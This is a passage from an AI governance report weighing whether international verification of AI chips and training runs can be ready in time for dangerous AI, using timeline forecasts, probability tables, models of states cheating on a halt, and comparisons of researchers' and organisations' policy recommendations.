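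The 2033 case with one dangerous year still passes at both rates, but every six-year case fails, including the one that appeared to pass with a closing date of 2040. For the window to cover a six-year danger period at 3x a year, the first dangerous training run would have to use 7.3 million H100-equivalents. The partial cover in the 2028 case also shrinks, from five years to about one year at 3x a year and to three or four months at 6x.

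### The chance that the window suffices

Single dates don't show how likely each case is. Suppose a forecaster gives dangerous AI a 30 per cent chance of arriving before 2029 and a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2029 or 2030, with the remaining 50 per cent spread thinly over later years. These weights are invented, but their median, the end of 2030, is close to the middle arrival date used earlier. Suppose also that the danger period is equally likely to last one year or six, whenever dangerous AI arrives.

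| Arrival | Chance | Danger periods that inspectors can cover | Contribution if length is independent of arrival | Contribution if late arrival means slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 30% | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 10% | One year and six | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 10% | One year | 5% | 6% |
| 2031–2034 | 16% | One year | 8% | 4% |
| 2035 | 4% | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | Neither | 0 | 0 |
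| After 2045 | 15% | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 23% | 20% |

The window suffices in 23 per cent of cases. In 30 per cent it fails because verification is not ready, and in the other 47 per cent because the window closes too soon. With on-chip methods alone, the window would suffice in only 2 per cent of cases.

The last column assumes that later arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely. The one-year danger period has a 90 per cent chance if AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, 60 per cent in 2029 or 2030, 25 per cent between 2031 and 2035, and 20 per cent after that. The two lengths remain equally likely overall. For arrivals between 2031 and 2034, the chance of success falls from 50 to 25 per cent, but the overall chance falls only from 23 to 20 per cent. Most of the cases in which this assumption shortens the danger period are early arrivals, which had already failed on readiness.

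The link may also not exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that even very early forecasts of AGI are compatible with a gradual takeoff. If the link ran the other way, with slow takeoffs concentrated in the early years to the same degree, the chance would be 26 per cent. With these weights, the answer changes by about three points in either direction depending on how arrival date and takeoff speed are assumed to be linked.

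The closing date matters far more. With independent lengths, the chance that the window suffices is zero if it closes in 2030, 16 per cent if in 2035 and 38 per cent if in 2040. If falling compute needs close the window first, every six-year danger period outlasts it and the chance is 18 per cent, whether those needs fall 3x or 6x a year. At 16x a year, the median of Scher's trend lines, the window stays open for only ten months, which is too short even for a one-year danger period, so the chance is zero.

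### What a year is worth

If inspectors are ready a year earlier, the window also covers cases where dangerous AI arrives in that year and the danger ends before the window closes. If the window closes a year later, it also covers cases where the danger ends in that added year and inspectors were ready when it began. The gain from either extension depends on how probable the added cases are.

The table adds a second forecaster with later timelines to show how this changes with the forecast. That forecaster gives 4 per cent to arrival before 2029, 4 per cent to 2029 to 2030, 20 per cent to 2031 to 2035, 40 per cent to 2036 to 2045, and 32 per cent to later years, with a median of mid-2041. One-year and six-year danger periods are again equally likely.

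| Change | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 11% |
| Inspectors ready in 2028, not 2029 | 38% | 13% |
| Window closes in 2037, not 2036 | 30% | 14% |
| Dangerous AI arrives a year later | 31% | 10% |
| Dangerous AI arrives a year earlier | 20% | 12% |

On the earlier forecast, being ready a year sooner adds 15 points, while having the window close a year later adds seven. On the later forecast, the extra year before closing adds slightly more than the earlier readiness, because arrival before 2029 was never likely.

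The value of an extra year also depends on the current dates. On the earlier forecast, moving readiness from 2031 to 2030 gains only five points, and moving on-chip methods from 2034 to 2033 gains two. Delaying the closing date helps most between 2035 and 2037, when six-year danger periods that began in 2029 and 2030 end. Each year of delay in that range adds seven points, compared with two to three for the years just before and after.

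The most valuable year is the hardest to get, because governments would have to sign by the end of 2026. Developers could instead slow down, which would be worth eight points on the earlier forecast if it delayed every arrival by a year. Both 2028 cases in the first table would then fit within the window, because inspectors would be ready by the 2029 arrival and even a six-year danger period would end in 2035.

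That gain assumes that negotiators keep working at the same pace. If the slowdown reduced the pressure on them and readiness also slipped by a year, only the closing date would stay the same, and the chance would fall to 16 per cent, lower than with no delay. On the later forecast, even a delay with no slippage lowers the chance by a percentage point, because it pushes more arrivals past the closing date than it keeps from arriving too early.

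### How a halt moves the other dates

These calculations treat the dates as fixed, but an agreement also changes them. The AI Futures Project's *ai 2040 plan a*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A halt postpones superintelligence, but verification must start when the halt does and last through both the halt and the danger period that follows.

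Take dangerous AI that would have arrived in 2030, with a one-year danger period. Without a halt, inspectors have to cover one year. Under a ten-year halt that starts in 2029, arrival moves to 2040, the danger ends in 2041, and inspectors have to cover 12 years. With a closing date of 2036, the longest halt that still fits is

C − D − A = 2036 − 1 − 2030 = 5 years.

If the danger period lasts six years, the same sum gives zero, and any halt at all would outlast the window.

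Coordination can also lengthen the danger period. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares AI companies that race with the same companies choosing a common pace. The common pace stretches an 18-month takeoff to 69 months and a 36-month takeoff to 84. The modelled chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 6 per cent in the first case and 4 per cent in the second. If the common pace adds only 12 months, the chance is 47 and 43 per cent. The probabilities come from assumptions that nobody can check, but the durations bear directly on the test. A fast takeoff could therefore produce a six-year danger period if companies are careful. A 69-month takeoff would have to start by the spring of 2030 to end before 2036.

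Proposals for a full halt need much more time. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, until researchers have solved the problem of making superintelligence safe, and think that five years might not be enough. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the people behind Plan A, argues that a five-year slowdown could reduce risk more than a ten-year one if developers used those years to get safety research out of capable AI systems and accepted less efficient but safer methods. If so, a shorter verified period would be enough, which matters because the window is short.

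Agreements also break down for reasons that have nothing to do with chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously degrading in its first ten years. This report assumes the risk is the same every year, which makes it about 7 per cent a year. An agreement would then have a 93 per cent chance of surviving one year, a 66 per cent chance of surviving six and a 13 per cent chance of surviving thirty. According to the Plan A team, quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, even a well-run full halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

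### Why a halt gets harder to check

A halt on AI development need not stop chipmaking. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses a case where both countries stop advancing their models while their data centres keep growing. It starts with a follower six months behind the leader. At first, about 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from learning the leader's methods. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, that learning runs out as the gap narrows, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

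Those 12 months shrink as the follower accumulates chips. If it starts cheating after a year of compliance, it needs 8.6 months to reach the frozen frontier, and after two years it needs 5.7 months.

The leader has to discover the breach within that time. Suppose inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, and the leader has w months in which a finding is still useful. The chance of a timely discovery is

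1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>,

so when w shrinks, m has to grow to deter the same cheat. With Gan's figures for what each country stands to win and lose, the rate that deters cheating is 0.383/w. That is 0.032 findings a month at the start of the pause, 0.044 after a year and 0.067 after two years. Neither country would pay for more than 0.056, because the monitoring would then cost more than cooperation was worth to it. The required rate reaches that limit after 18.9 months.

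In Gan's example, inspectors can keep working, but monitoring becomes steadily more expensive until one country would rather race. Governments that expect the window to close only when inspectors can no longer monitor would miss this. The closing date therefore depends on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold for 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would have reason to start. An agreement that also commits both sides to equal safety research, and verifies it, lasts 25.5 months. These periods are all far shorter than the 60-month pause in Plan A, which runs from 2035 to 2040.

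The estimates in months deserve little weight. They depend heavily on the values a country places on survival and on control, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values. The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the same simulation the leader still reaches top-expert AI first after the pause ends. The direction of the result is more reliable, because accumulating chips shorten a cheater's path under almost any assumptions.

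A cautious government would put the closing date earlier than Gan does, because the lowest rate of findings that deters cheating still leaves a breach with a 68 per cent chance of success. Keeping that chance below 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month even at the start of the pause, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

*five counterintuitive insights from plan a* calls chips built during a halt "dry tinder", because if the deal collapsed, developers would resume the race with far more compute and takeoff would be faster. Plan A would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that if the deal failed and one country moved to seize its rival's machines, the owner would destroy them. Halting chip production would be simpler, but Plan A lets it continue so that developers have enough compute to use safer, less efficient methods.

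### What limits on research would do

Falling compute needs are the other force that closes the window during a halt, and governments could slow the fall directly by restricting research. Scher and colleagues would ban work that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that otherwise even ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

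The table shows how long the window stays open at different rates of efficiency gain, if the first dangerous model needs 100,000 H100-equivalents. In one column, inspectors can find clusters of 10,000. In the other, they can enforce the limit of 16 that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored sites.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Window if inspectors find clusters of 10,000 | Window if they find anything above 16 |
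|---|---|---|
| 6x | 1.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 3x | 2.1 years | 8.0 years |
| 1.5x | 5.7 years | 22 years |
| 1.2x | 13 years | 48 years |

The right-hand column is a generous best case, because it assumes inspectors can find 16 chips, which fit in two servers that could stand in a cupboard. Even then, the halt lasts less than a decade if the yearly gain is 3x. A halt that lasts for decades needs both very fine detection and research limits strong enough to cut the yearly gain to roughly 1.5x or less. If inspectors can find only clusters of 10,000 chips or more, a ten-year halt needs a yearly gain below 1.26x.

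The sudden jumps in efficiency described earlier could also use up the margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A discovery of that size would shrink a tenfold margin to about 1.4x, and at 3x a year the remainder would last less than four months. Their research limits are partly meant to prevent such jumps.

Enforcing the limits would depend mostly on keeping track of researchers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research. This check is useful only at sites inspectors can enter.

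Plan A rejects surveillance of researchers and would have developers publish nearly all their research. It relies on making most progress through monitored compute, so that covert projects gain little from the published research. According to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, about 38 per cent of capability progress would still leak in a form covert projects could use, compared with 7 per cent if researchers worked in strict isolation.

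Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a state hiding the other 1.5 per cent would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The efficiency formula allows a rough check. If a dangerous training run at first needed as much compute as the whole tracked stock, an assumption that favours the plan, the hidden chips would be enough after 3.8 years with algorithmic efficiency improving 3x a year. It would take ten years only if efficiency improved about 1.5x a year. The plan's own model includes many factors this formula omits, such as the shortage of compute for experiments. But on this arithmetic, Plan A needs algorithmic progress to be nearly as slow as a halt requires, and it proposes to achieve this without banning the research.

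### Mistakes that reverse the result

Planning around a forecast's median can give the opposite answer to planning around its full range of outcomes. The earlier forecast gives only a 23 per cent chance of passing the test, but its median suggests a comfortable pass. The median arrival is the end of 2030 and the average danger period is three and a half years, so the danger ends in mid-2034, with inspectors ready and the window open. The later forecast's median fails by years, although 11 per cent of its cases pass.

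The first section mentioned the objection that moving a median by two years barely changes the chance of AGI by any given date. Whether that is true depends on the shape of the forecast. Delaying every arrival in the later forecast by two years lowers the chance of arrival before 2036 from 28 to 20 per cent. The same delay in the earlier forecast lowers the chance of arrival before 2029, which is when inspectors would come too late, from 30 per cent to zero. A two-year disagreement therefore matters mainly when the two years fall near a readiness date.

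*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that because a broad range of timelines is plausible, developers need an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures they can put in place quickly if timelines turn out to be short. For verification, that would mean preparing registries and training inspectors now, without waiting for on-chip methods.

Mixed definitions are harder to spot because every number in the calculation may be correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives a date for "Exceptional AGI", which matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Somebody could consistently expect fully automated AI research in 2028 and Exceptional AGI in 2033. Entering 2033 as the arrival date, with a one-year danger period, gives the only pass in the first table, but entering 2028 gives a fail, even though the person's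 forecast is the same.

The length of the danger period can be confused in the same way. In Gan's model, getting from the automated coder to top-expert AI takes 18 months at full speed, but the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 of those months. If the danger starts at the halfway point and ends with top-expert AI, it lasts about three months, and using the 18-month figure would make it about six times too long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that AI could advance rapidly inside laboratories while the economy changed slowly. A government that measured takeoff by economic growth might then think it had years left.

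Leaving out readiness is the most common mistake and, on the earlier forecast, the largest. If every arrival before the window closes counts as a success, the chance of success is 70 per cent. Requiring the window to stay open until the danger ends lowers it to 53 per cent. Also requiring readiness, meaning that inspectors are in place when the danger begins, lowers it by another 30 points.

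## How researchers' forecasts shape what they call urgent

People who write about AI governance use forecasts to decide what to do first, but having shorter timelines is only weakly linked to stronger support for verification. Some people whose forecasts are ten years apart agree that governments should first locate AI chips, test monitoring equipment and start talks between the United States and China. Others agree that powerful AI could arrive by 2027 but want opposite policies. Their beliefs about how dangerous AI is, and about whether rival governments can cooperate, explain more of the difference than their forecasts do.

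### Campos's separate plans for early and late AGI

Campos's 2022 forum post was an early attempt to derive priorities from a forecast. Miles Brundage, who later worked on two of the verification reports described above, had argued that the right actions are mostly the same on any timeline. Campos disagreed, at least for forecasts that differ by more than a couple of years, and sorted his recommendations by whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030.

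| Recommendation | Matters more if AGI comes | Campos's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage AI companies to think about security | Before 2030 | 85% |
| Reach senior researchers and highly motivated young people | Before 2030 | 80% |
| Be wary of large-scale coordination efforts | Before 2030 | 80% |
| Work on how companies govern themselves | Before 2030 | 75% |
| Avoid publicising the risk to the general public | Before 2030 | 60% |
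| Build up the community of people working on the problem | After 2030 | 90% |
| Build an AI safety community in China | After 2030 | 80% |
| Coordinate with national governments | After 2030 | 65% |

Each percentage is his confidence that a step matters more on one timeline than on the other, not the chance that the step would work. One commenter objected that the percentages leave out how much more the step matters, which someone choosing between steps needs to know.

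Campos's main reason was that advocates need years to change national policy. If AGI came before 2030, he therefore preferred to influence the fewer than 15 companies that could build it. If it came later, he expected governments to have joined the race and China to matter more.

Compute governance fits awkwardly into this scheme. Campos thought there was room for it before 2030 because chipmaking was concentrated, for instance by encouraging suppliers to build safety mechanisms into chips. But a verification regime is a large-scale coordination effort, and he warned against relying on those when time is short. He wrote that anyone whose plan relied on one should probably start building the coalition within the next few years. Those years have passed without an agreement that inspectors could verify.

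When a commenter replied that compute governance takes time and needs governments, Campos answered that international coordination might require persuading only a couple of people in each government. Another commenter doubted that governments would stay uninvolved until 2030. In the 1990s and 2000s, people expected private companies to lead in cyber weapons, but states now direct the largest attacks. A third thought that companies seldom adopt costly safeguards when asked, but do so when a powerful state requires it. Chip restrictions, the White House accord and the dialogue with China all came from governments before 2030, which favours the last two commenters' views.

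Campos also answered the complaint that he treated timelines as single dates. He agreed that large funders should plan for the whole range of possible dates, but thought this was too much for one person or organisation. He thought each should instead choose a year and aim to solve their part of the problem by then. This division of labour is reasonable if somebody checks that the chosen years differ.

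### Where a given effort does the most good

Forethought approaches the choice through leverage, its term for the expected effect of a strategy if a particular timeline comes true. It considers the likelihood of that timeline separately.

People often say that short timelines offer the most leverage because few others are preparing for them and the risk of AI taking over is higher. Forethought's reply is that preventing a takeover is worth more when the future it saves is better. If some work lowers the chance of takeover by Δp, and V is the value of a future without one, the gain is

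Δp × V.

Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated V, the chance of reaching a near-best future if nobody loses control to AI, for each of the three scenarios described earlier. Each multiplied four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values hold power, and that society then reaches a good result through reasoning and bargaining.

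| Fully automated AI research by the end of | Mia's estimate of V | Will's estimate of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but the order stays the same. The 2027 scenario loses value mainly because a fast takeoff makes extreme concentration of power more likely. The 2045 scenario loses value mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence.

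On these figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. For someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, the cut in the 2027 scenario would have to be 2.6 to 3.1 points.

Forethought concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years. Well-informed people who can start immediately should favour the short end of that range, and funders the long end, because nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. Work on making the future better in other ways, such as preventing coups, has the most leverage if full automation takes more than ten years. The contributors admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first.

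Verification does not fit the general ranking well. Inspectors could hardly be ready by the end of 2027, so even talented people starting new verification work could achieve very little in the shortest scenario. In the 2045 scenario, the window will probably have closed. Verification work therefore has the most leverage at dates in between, when inspectors could be ready and could still find the chips. This is an inference from the four-date test, and Forethought's contributors might not accept it.

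One of their recommendations bears on verification. They think a strong AI safety community in China is most valuable on longer timelines, partly because it would take a long time to build. An inspection regime would need Chinese engineers whom their government trusts and foreign inspectors can work with, and nobody can train them in the months after a crisis.

Delaying verification work would make it harder, even if dangerous AI were 15 years away, because each year would add unregistered chips and lithography machines for inspectors to find later. Some agreements also need steps that can only happen one after another, such as joint testing before either side trusts a device. Verification is therefore an exception to the common argument that people should do the work for short timelines now and the work for long timelines later. That argument, which is sensible for most governance work,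 holds that little is lost by waiting if dangerous AI is far off, and that switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts have disagreed for so long, he says, that nobody should feel confident in a narrow range of years. His median is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from three to 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. Such AI may come some time after the fully automated AI research that earlier sections treated as the arrival of dangerous AI.

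Ord uses an older forecast by Kokotajlo to show how much uncertainty a median leaves out. The forecast gave a 28 per cent chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all mental work during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent for the next term, 13 per cent for the one after and 24 per cent for later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be unprepared in about two cases out of three.

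Ministers may respond to this uncertainty in two ways that Ord considers mistakes. They may pick whichever date suits them, like a mayor who hears of a 20 per cent chance that the local volcano will erupt next year and carries on as if it won't. Or they may wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until the events are under way. Ord wants governments to hedge much more against early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have moved from hedging against short timelines to betting on them.

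He also estimates how much value a slow project loses because it might come too late. He thinks transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that pays off in five years keeps 80 per cent of its value. Mechanisms built into chips, which earlier estimates put at mid-2032 to late 2034, would lose more, between a fifth and a half.

Unlike Ord's examples, such as writing a book, verification can come too early for the danger as well as too late. He gives AI about a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2029 and a 50 per cent chance of arriving after 2038, which leaves 40 per cent for the years between. On those figures, a regime that worked from 2029 to 2036, as in the previous section's scenarios, would have less than a 40 per cent chance of covering the danger period, even if that period were very short. Somebody with Ord's forecast could therefore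 reasonably conclude that chip tracking will probably be useless.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord, by contrast, called for a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China. He thinks that AI improving itself probably won't cause an explosion in capabilities, but he cannot rule out transformative AI within nine months. He also expects agreement to become easier if progress is gradual, because increasingly capable systems would make the danger visible to both governments.

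Ord complained that people who have thought about verification for less than a day conclude that it is impossible. In his Cold War example, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted proof that the other was giving up bombers. Somebody eventually thought of sawing the bombers in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for spy planes to photograph. For AI, he suggests inspections, matched destruction of chips, and chips that report their location.

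Matched destruction would be easy to verify, but it would not solve the problem of untracked chips, which Ord had in mind when he suggested it. Each side could hide some of its chips. If both destroyed half of their declared chips, the hidden ones would remain, and their number relative to the declared stock would double. The method would work better alongside a search for hidden chips.

Ord's essay also gives a reason to doubt chip tracking on long timelines. He advises people who take those timelines seriously to be less excited about approaches tailored to today's world, since there were no large language models nine years ago. Chip tracking is highly tailored to today's world because it relies on a handful of chip suppliers. His recommendation makes more sense if verification means a wide set of methods that researchers keep developing, with chip tracking as the first.

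He prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development will restart automatically, whereas a moratorium ends only if society finds a strong case for ending it. He grants that compute could accumulate during a moratorium, and suggests extending the restrictions to the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment. Those companies' sales records would also help inspectors count lithography machines. He hopes moral norms will help sustain the moratorium too, noting that preventing human cloning has not required inspectors in every laboratory.

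### When a moratorium looks best

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three broad approaches under different assumptions about how soon AI can fully replace a remote worker at any important task and how hard it is to align AI systems with human intentions. Under cooperative development, governments regulate AI and help responsible developers build defences before dangerous abilities spread. Under strategic advantage, the United States and its allies race to build safe AI first and use their lead to protect everyone. The third approach is a global moratorium.

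| Time left | Favoured if alignment is easy | Favoured if alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if only about three years remain | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

The table simplifies their results, which also cover cases of moderate difficulty, where they think the choice is least clear.

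A moratorium does better on short timelines because rapid progress leaves no time for ordinary regulation, and misuse and conflict become more likely even if alignment is easy. On long timelines, researchers might solve alignment while society benefits from AI.

The comparison assumes that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that the reader starts with no preference among them. The researchers rank a moratorium as the hardest of the three to enact. The readiness condition makes this difficulty clearer, because a moratorium is most attractive when there is least time to prepare its verification. If three years remain, inspectors could at best check a crude halt at known data centres.

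If dangerous AI is more than 20 years away, the closing of the verification window matters less, because the favoured strategy depends more on regulation and defensive technology than on preventing secret training runs. If it is 5 to 20 years away and alignment is very hard, governments would want a moratorium and might still have time to verify it. People who think this second case is likely have the strongest reason to start building verification now.

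The researchers also value cooperative development for its flexibility, because governments could later tighten its rules into a moratorium, whereas an arms race is much harder to leave. Verification research preserves this flexibility regardless of one's views on alignment.

### Organisations that call for action now

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a wide range of dates but treats the matter as very urgent. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, it expected AI to become smarter than the smartest humans, perhaps in the 2020s or 2030s. It proposed building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand, and then halting development at some later point. The team acknowledged disagreement about the halt but thought the ability to halt should be uncontroversial.

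In a later report, Scher and colleagues from the same team explain why they would not wait until the danger is closer to pause. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities. They also expect delay to bring faster feedback loops, more chips in more places and looser supply chains. They believe the agreement they propose would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that better algorithms or new methods could make it inadequate.

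Their urgency depends at least as much on the size of the risk as on its date. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, so pushing their forecast ten years later would probably not change what they recommend. The extra decade would, however, give governments time for the staged version of the plan, which starts with transparency and confidence-building and adds restrictions as political support grows.

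The team's newest work addresses the same concerns. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six papers for a workshop in Seoul, including one on how states lose the option to govern AI by delaying, one on distributed training, and one on restricting AI research.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button", a global system for blocking training runs above a threshold. One of them works with the campaign group PauseAI. They cited a forecast by Kokotajlo and others that leading laboratories could cross critical danger thresholds in 2027 or 2028, and concluded that coordinated planning had to begin immediately, before the window for effective intervention closed.

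Only some of the eleven proposed methods fit that forecast. Chip registries and export controls, for example, could start fairly soon, but others, including caps on operations and licences enforced inside the chip, need hardware that would not be widespread until the 2030s. If the danger comes in 2027 or 2028, those methods would arrive at least four years too late. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of the eleven from Scher and Thiergart, so the agreement between the two groups is not independent evidence that the methods would work.

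Anthropic also used a 2027 forecast to argue that a window was closing, in its case the strategic window for export controls. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the company told the US government that this window "is now—not later". It estimated that powerful AI could emerge by 2027 and that the first nation to develop it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It therefore wanted to keep advanced chips out of China while American chips were clearly better. It argued that by 2027, countries limited to older chips could face training costs ten times as high.

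That is an argument for keeping a lead over China, not for mutual verification, and the two aims can conflict. *Broad Timelines* warns that by 2035 export controls may have backfired, because China would have had a strong incentive and 13 years to build its own chip industry. This hardly matters if powerful AI arrives in 2027, but if it arrives in 2035, the controls may have made the verification window close sooner. Whether someone should want strict controls therefore depends heavily on their timeline, even if verification is their only aim.

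By 2026, people in the same industry were asking for coordination with China. In July, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a letter to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that at that year's World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Anthropic already expected powerful AI by 2027 when it asked for export controls, so a short timeline cannot by itself explain the new emphasis on coordination.

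To keep the option of cooperation open, IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also wants Congress to make sure companies can build data centres in America. The two recommendations are compatible as long as inspectors eventually get access to the new data centres.

Even a plan to build AGI in a single centralised project can include verification. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the US government set up a dedicated project to develop ways to check compliance with treaties, partly through a defence contract with Nvidia for mechanisms built into chips. The aim is to keep open the option of abandoning the race and agreeing with other countries to delay AGI.

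### Doubts about compute governance

Some objections to compute governance depend on timelines, such as the claims that it will come too late or that chipmaking will have spread. Others, such as Caputo's warning about laws based on training compute, apply whatever the timeline.

Supporters concede much of this. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan may rely too heavily on AI continuing to need large amounts of compute. They see early signs of change in models that use more compute when they answer questions. The MIRI team's list of about 400 research questions includes how viable compute governance is.

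Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts meet regularly to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and that governments let regulators act on their advice quickly. This keeps the rule up to date, but it helps only if the inspectorate can grow as fast as the number of data centres the rule covers.

Critics of regulation add that rules may slow careful companies without stopping careless ones. Verification partly answers this objection, because it is meant to catch those who ignore the rules. It doesn't address the objection that China would never negotiate in good faith. People who believe that tend to prefer export controls, however soon they expect advanced AI.

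### What surveys show

A survey could test whether people with earlier forecasts want governments to act sooner. The best-known surveys of AI researchers cover forecasts and perceived risk, but not when respondents want governments to act. According to *Broad Timelines*, Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of researchers from leading AI conferences in 2022 and 2023, asking when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The expected wait shrank by about 30 per cent in one year, but the range of individual answers remained very wide. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything.

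These figures describe the whole group, so they do not show whether the researchers with the earliest forecasts most want action. They also come from people who build AI systems, and governance researchers may differ. Many people probably entered AI governance because they already thought the danger was near, so short timelines and a sense of urgency would go together in that field even if neither caused the other.

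*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes surveying American and Chinese experts about the risks and the most promising responses. It predicts that their answers will at first be contradictory, with no clear majority but some unexpected agreement across borders, and that views will converge as the risks become more apparent. The survey would be more useful for planning verification if each expert also gave a range of dates for the arrival of advanced AI and the latest year in which inspections could start and still be worthwhile. Two experts with the same timeline might give very different years, depending on how long they expect the danger to last.

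### Where the first steps agree and where they part

Until somebody runs that survey, the evidence consists of what a few people have written. The table covers those who give both a date and a recommendation.

| Source | Forecast | What to do first | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No date of their own; they cite medians of 2028 to 2033 for automated AI research | Transparency, then locating chips | A halt, possibly for decades |
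| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028 | Joint planning of chip tracking and limits | A pause on large training runs |
| Ord, interviewed by Wiblin | Median of 2038, with a very wide range | A verifiable agreement, alongside slower projects | A moratorium on superintelligence |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Powerful AI by 2027 | Stricter export controls | An American lead |

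The first three rows have the same aim and largely the same first step, although their forecasts differ by about ten years. Anthropic's forecast is close to that of Al Ramiah and colleagues, but its recommendation differs from the other three. Four examples are too few to establish a rule, and they come from people who published because they had something to recommend. But they show that people can expect a long timeline and still want early preparation.

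The four-date test partly explains the agreement. Registering chips early brings the readiness date forward, which helps if dangerous AI comes soon. If it comes late, the registry also pushes the closing date back, because inspectors can follow the industry as it grows. Few other measures help in both cases. Two that do are training inspectors and testing equipment against deliberate attacks, though testing helps less if it concerns devices that will not be widespread for years.

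Views differ on what should happen after that, and sometimes on whether first steps are enough. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises states against keeping open the option to stop AI research without stopping it yet, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. IFP and MIRI's Off Switch proposal both put the ability to stop first. The treaty's advice is easier to defend on a 2027 timeline, since an option that takes three years to build would come too late. On Ord's timeline, a government that built the option first would probably still have time to use it.

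Forecasts also affect which verification methods researchers favour. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 should put almost all their resources into inspections, whistleblowers and registries, while someone whose median forecast is 2038 should also fund mechanisms inside chips. Forethought and Ord both suggest that different people specialise in different timelines, so that society as a whole covers the range.

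Ord also argues that if dangerous AI is likely to arrive under a later president, advocates should be less willing to compromise their principles to please the current one, or to make predictions that would discredit them if nothing happened by 2028. Advocates who expect it within two years have to work with the current president.

Spending has lagged well behind the calls for urgency. Baker and colleagues reported that, as of early 2025, little or no work was being done on the specific research problems in AI verification. Ordinary security research does not cover the possibility that a government, its chip designers and its cloud companies might all collude to deceive inspectors. Baker and colleagues found partial exceptions in $4.1 million of grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for mechanisms built into chips. The 2024 grants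 would have bought roughly 130 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16. Baker and colleagues would spend new money first on pilots, then on attacks by world-class testers such as intelligence agencies, and only then on manufacturing. That order makes the best use of scarce experts, but each stage has to wait for the one before it.
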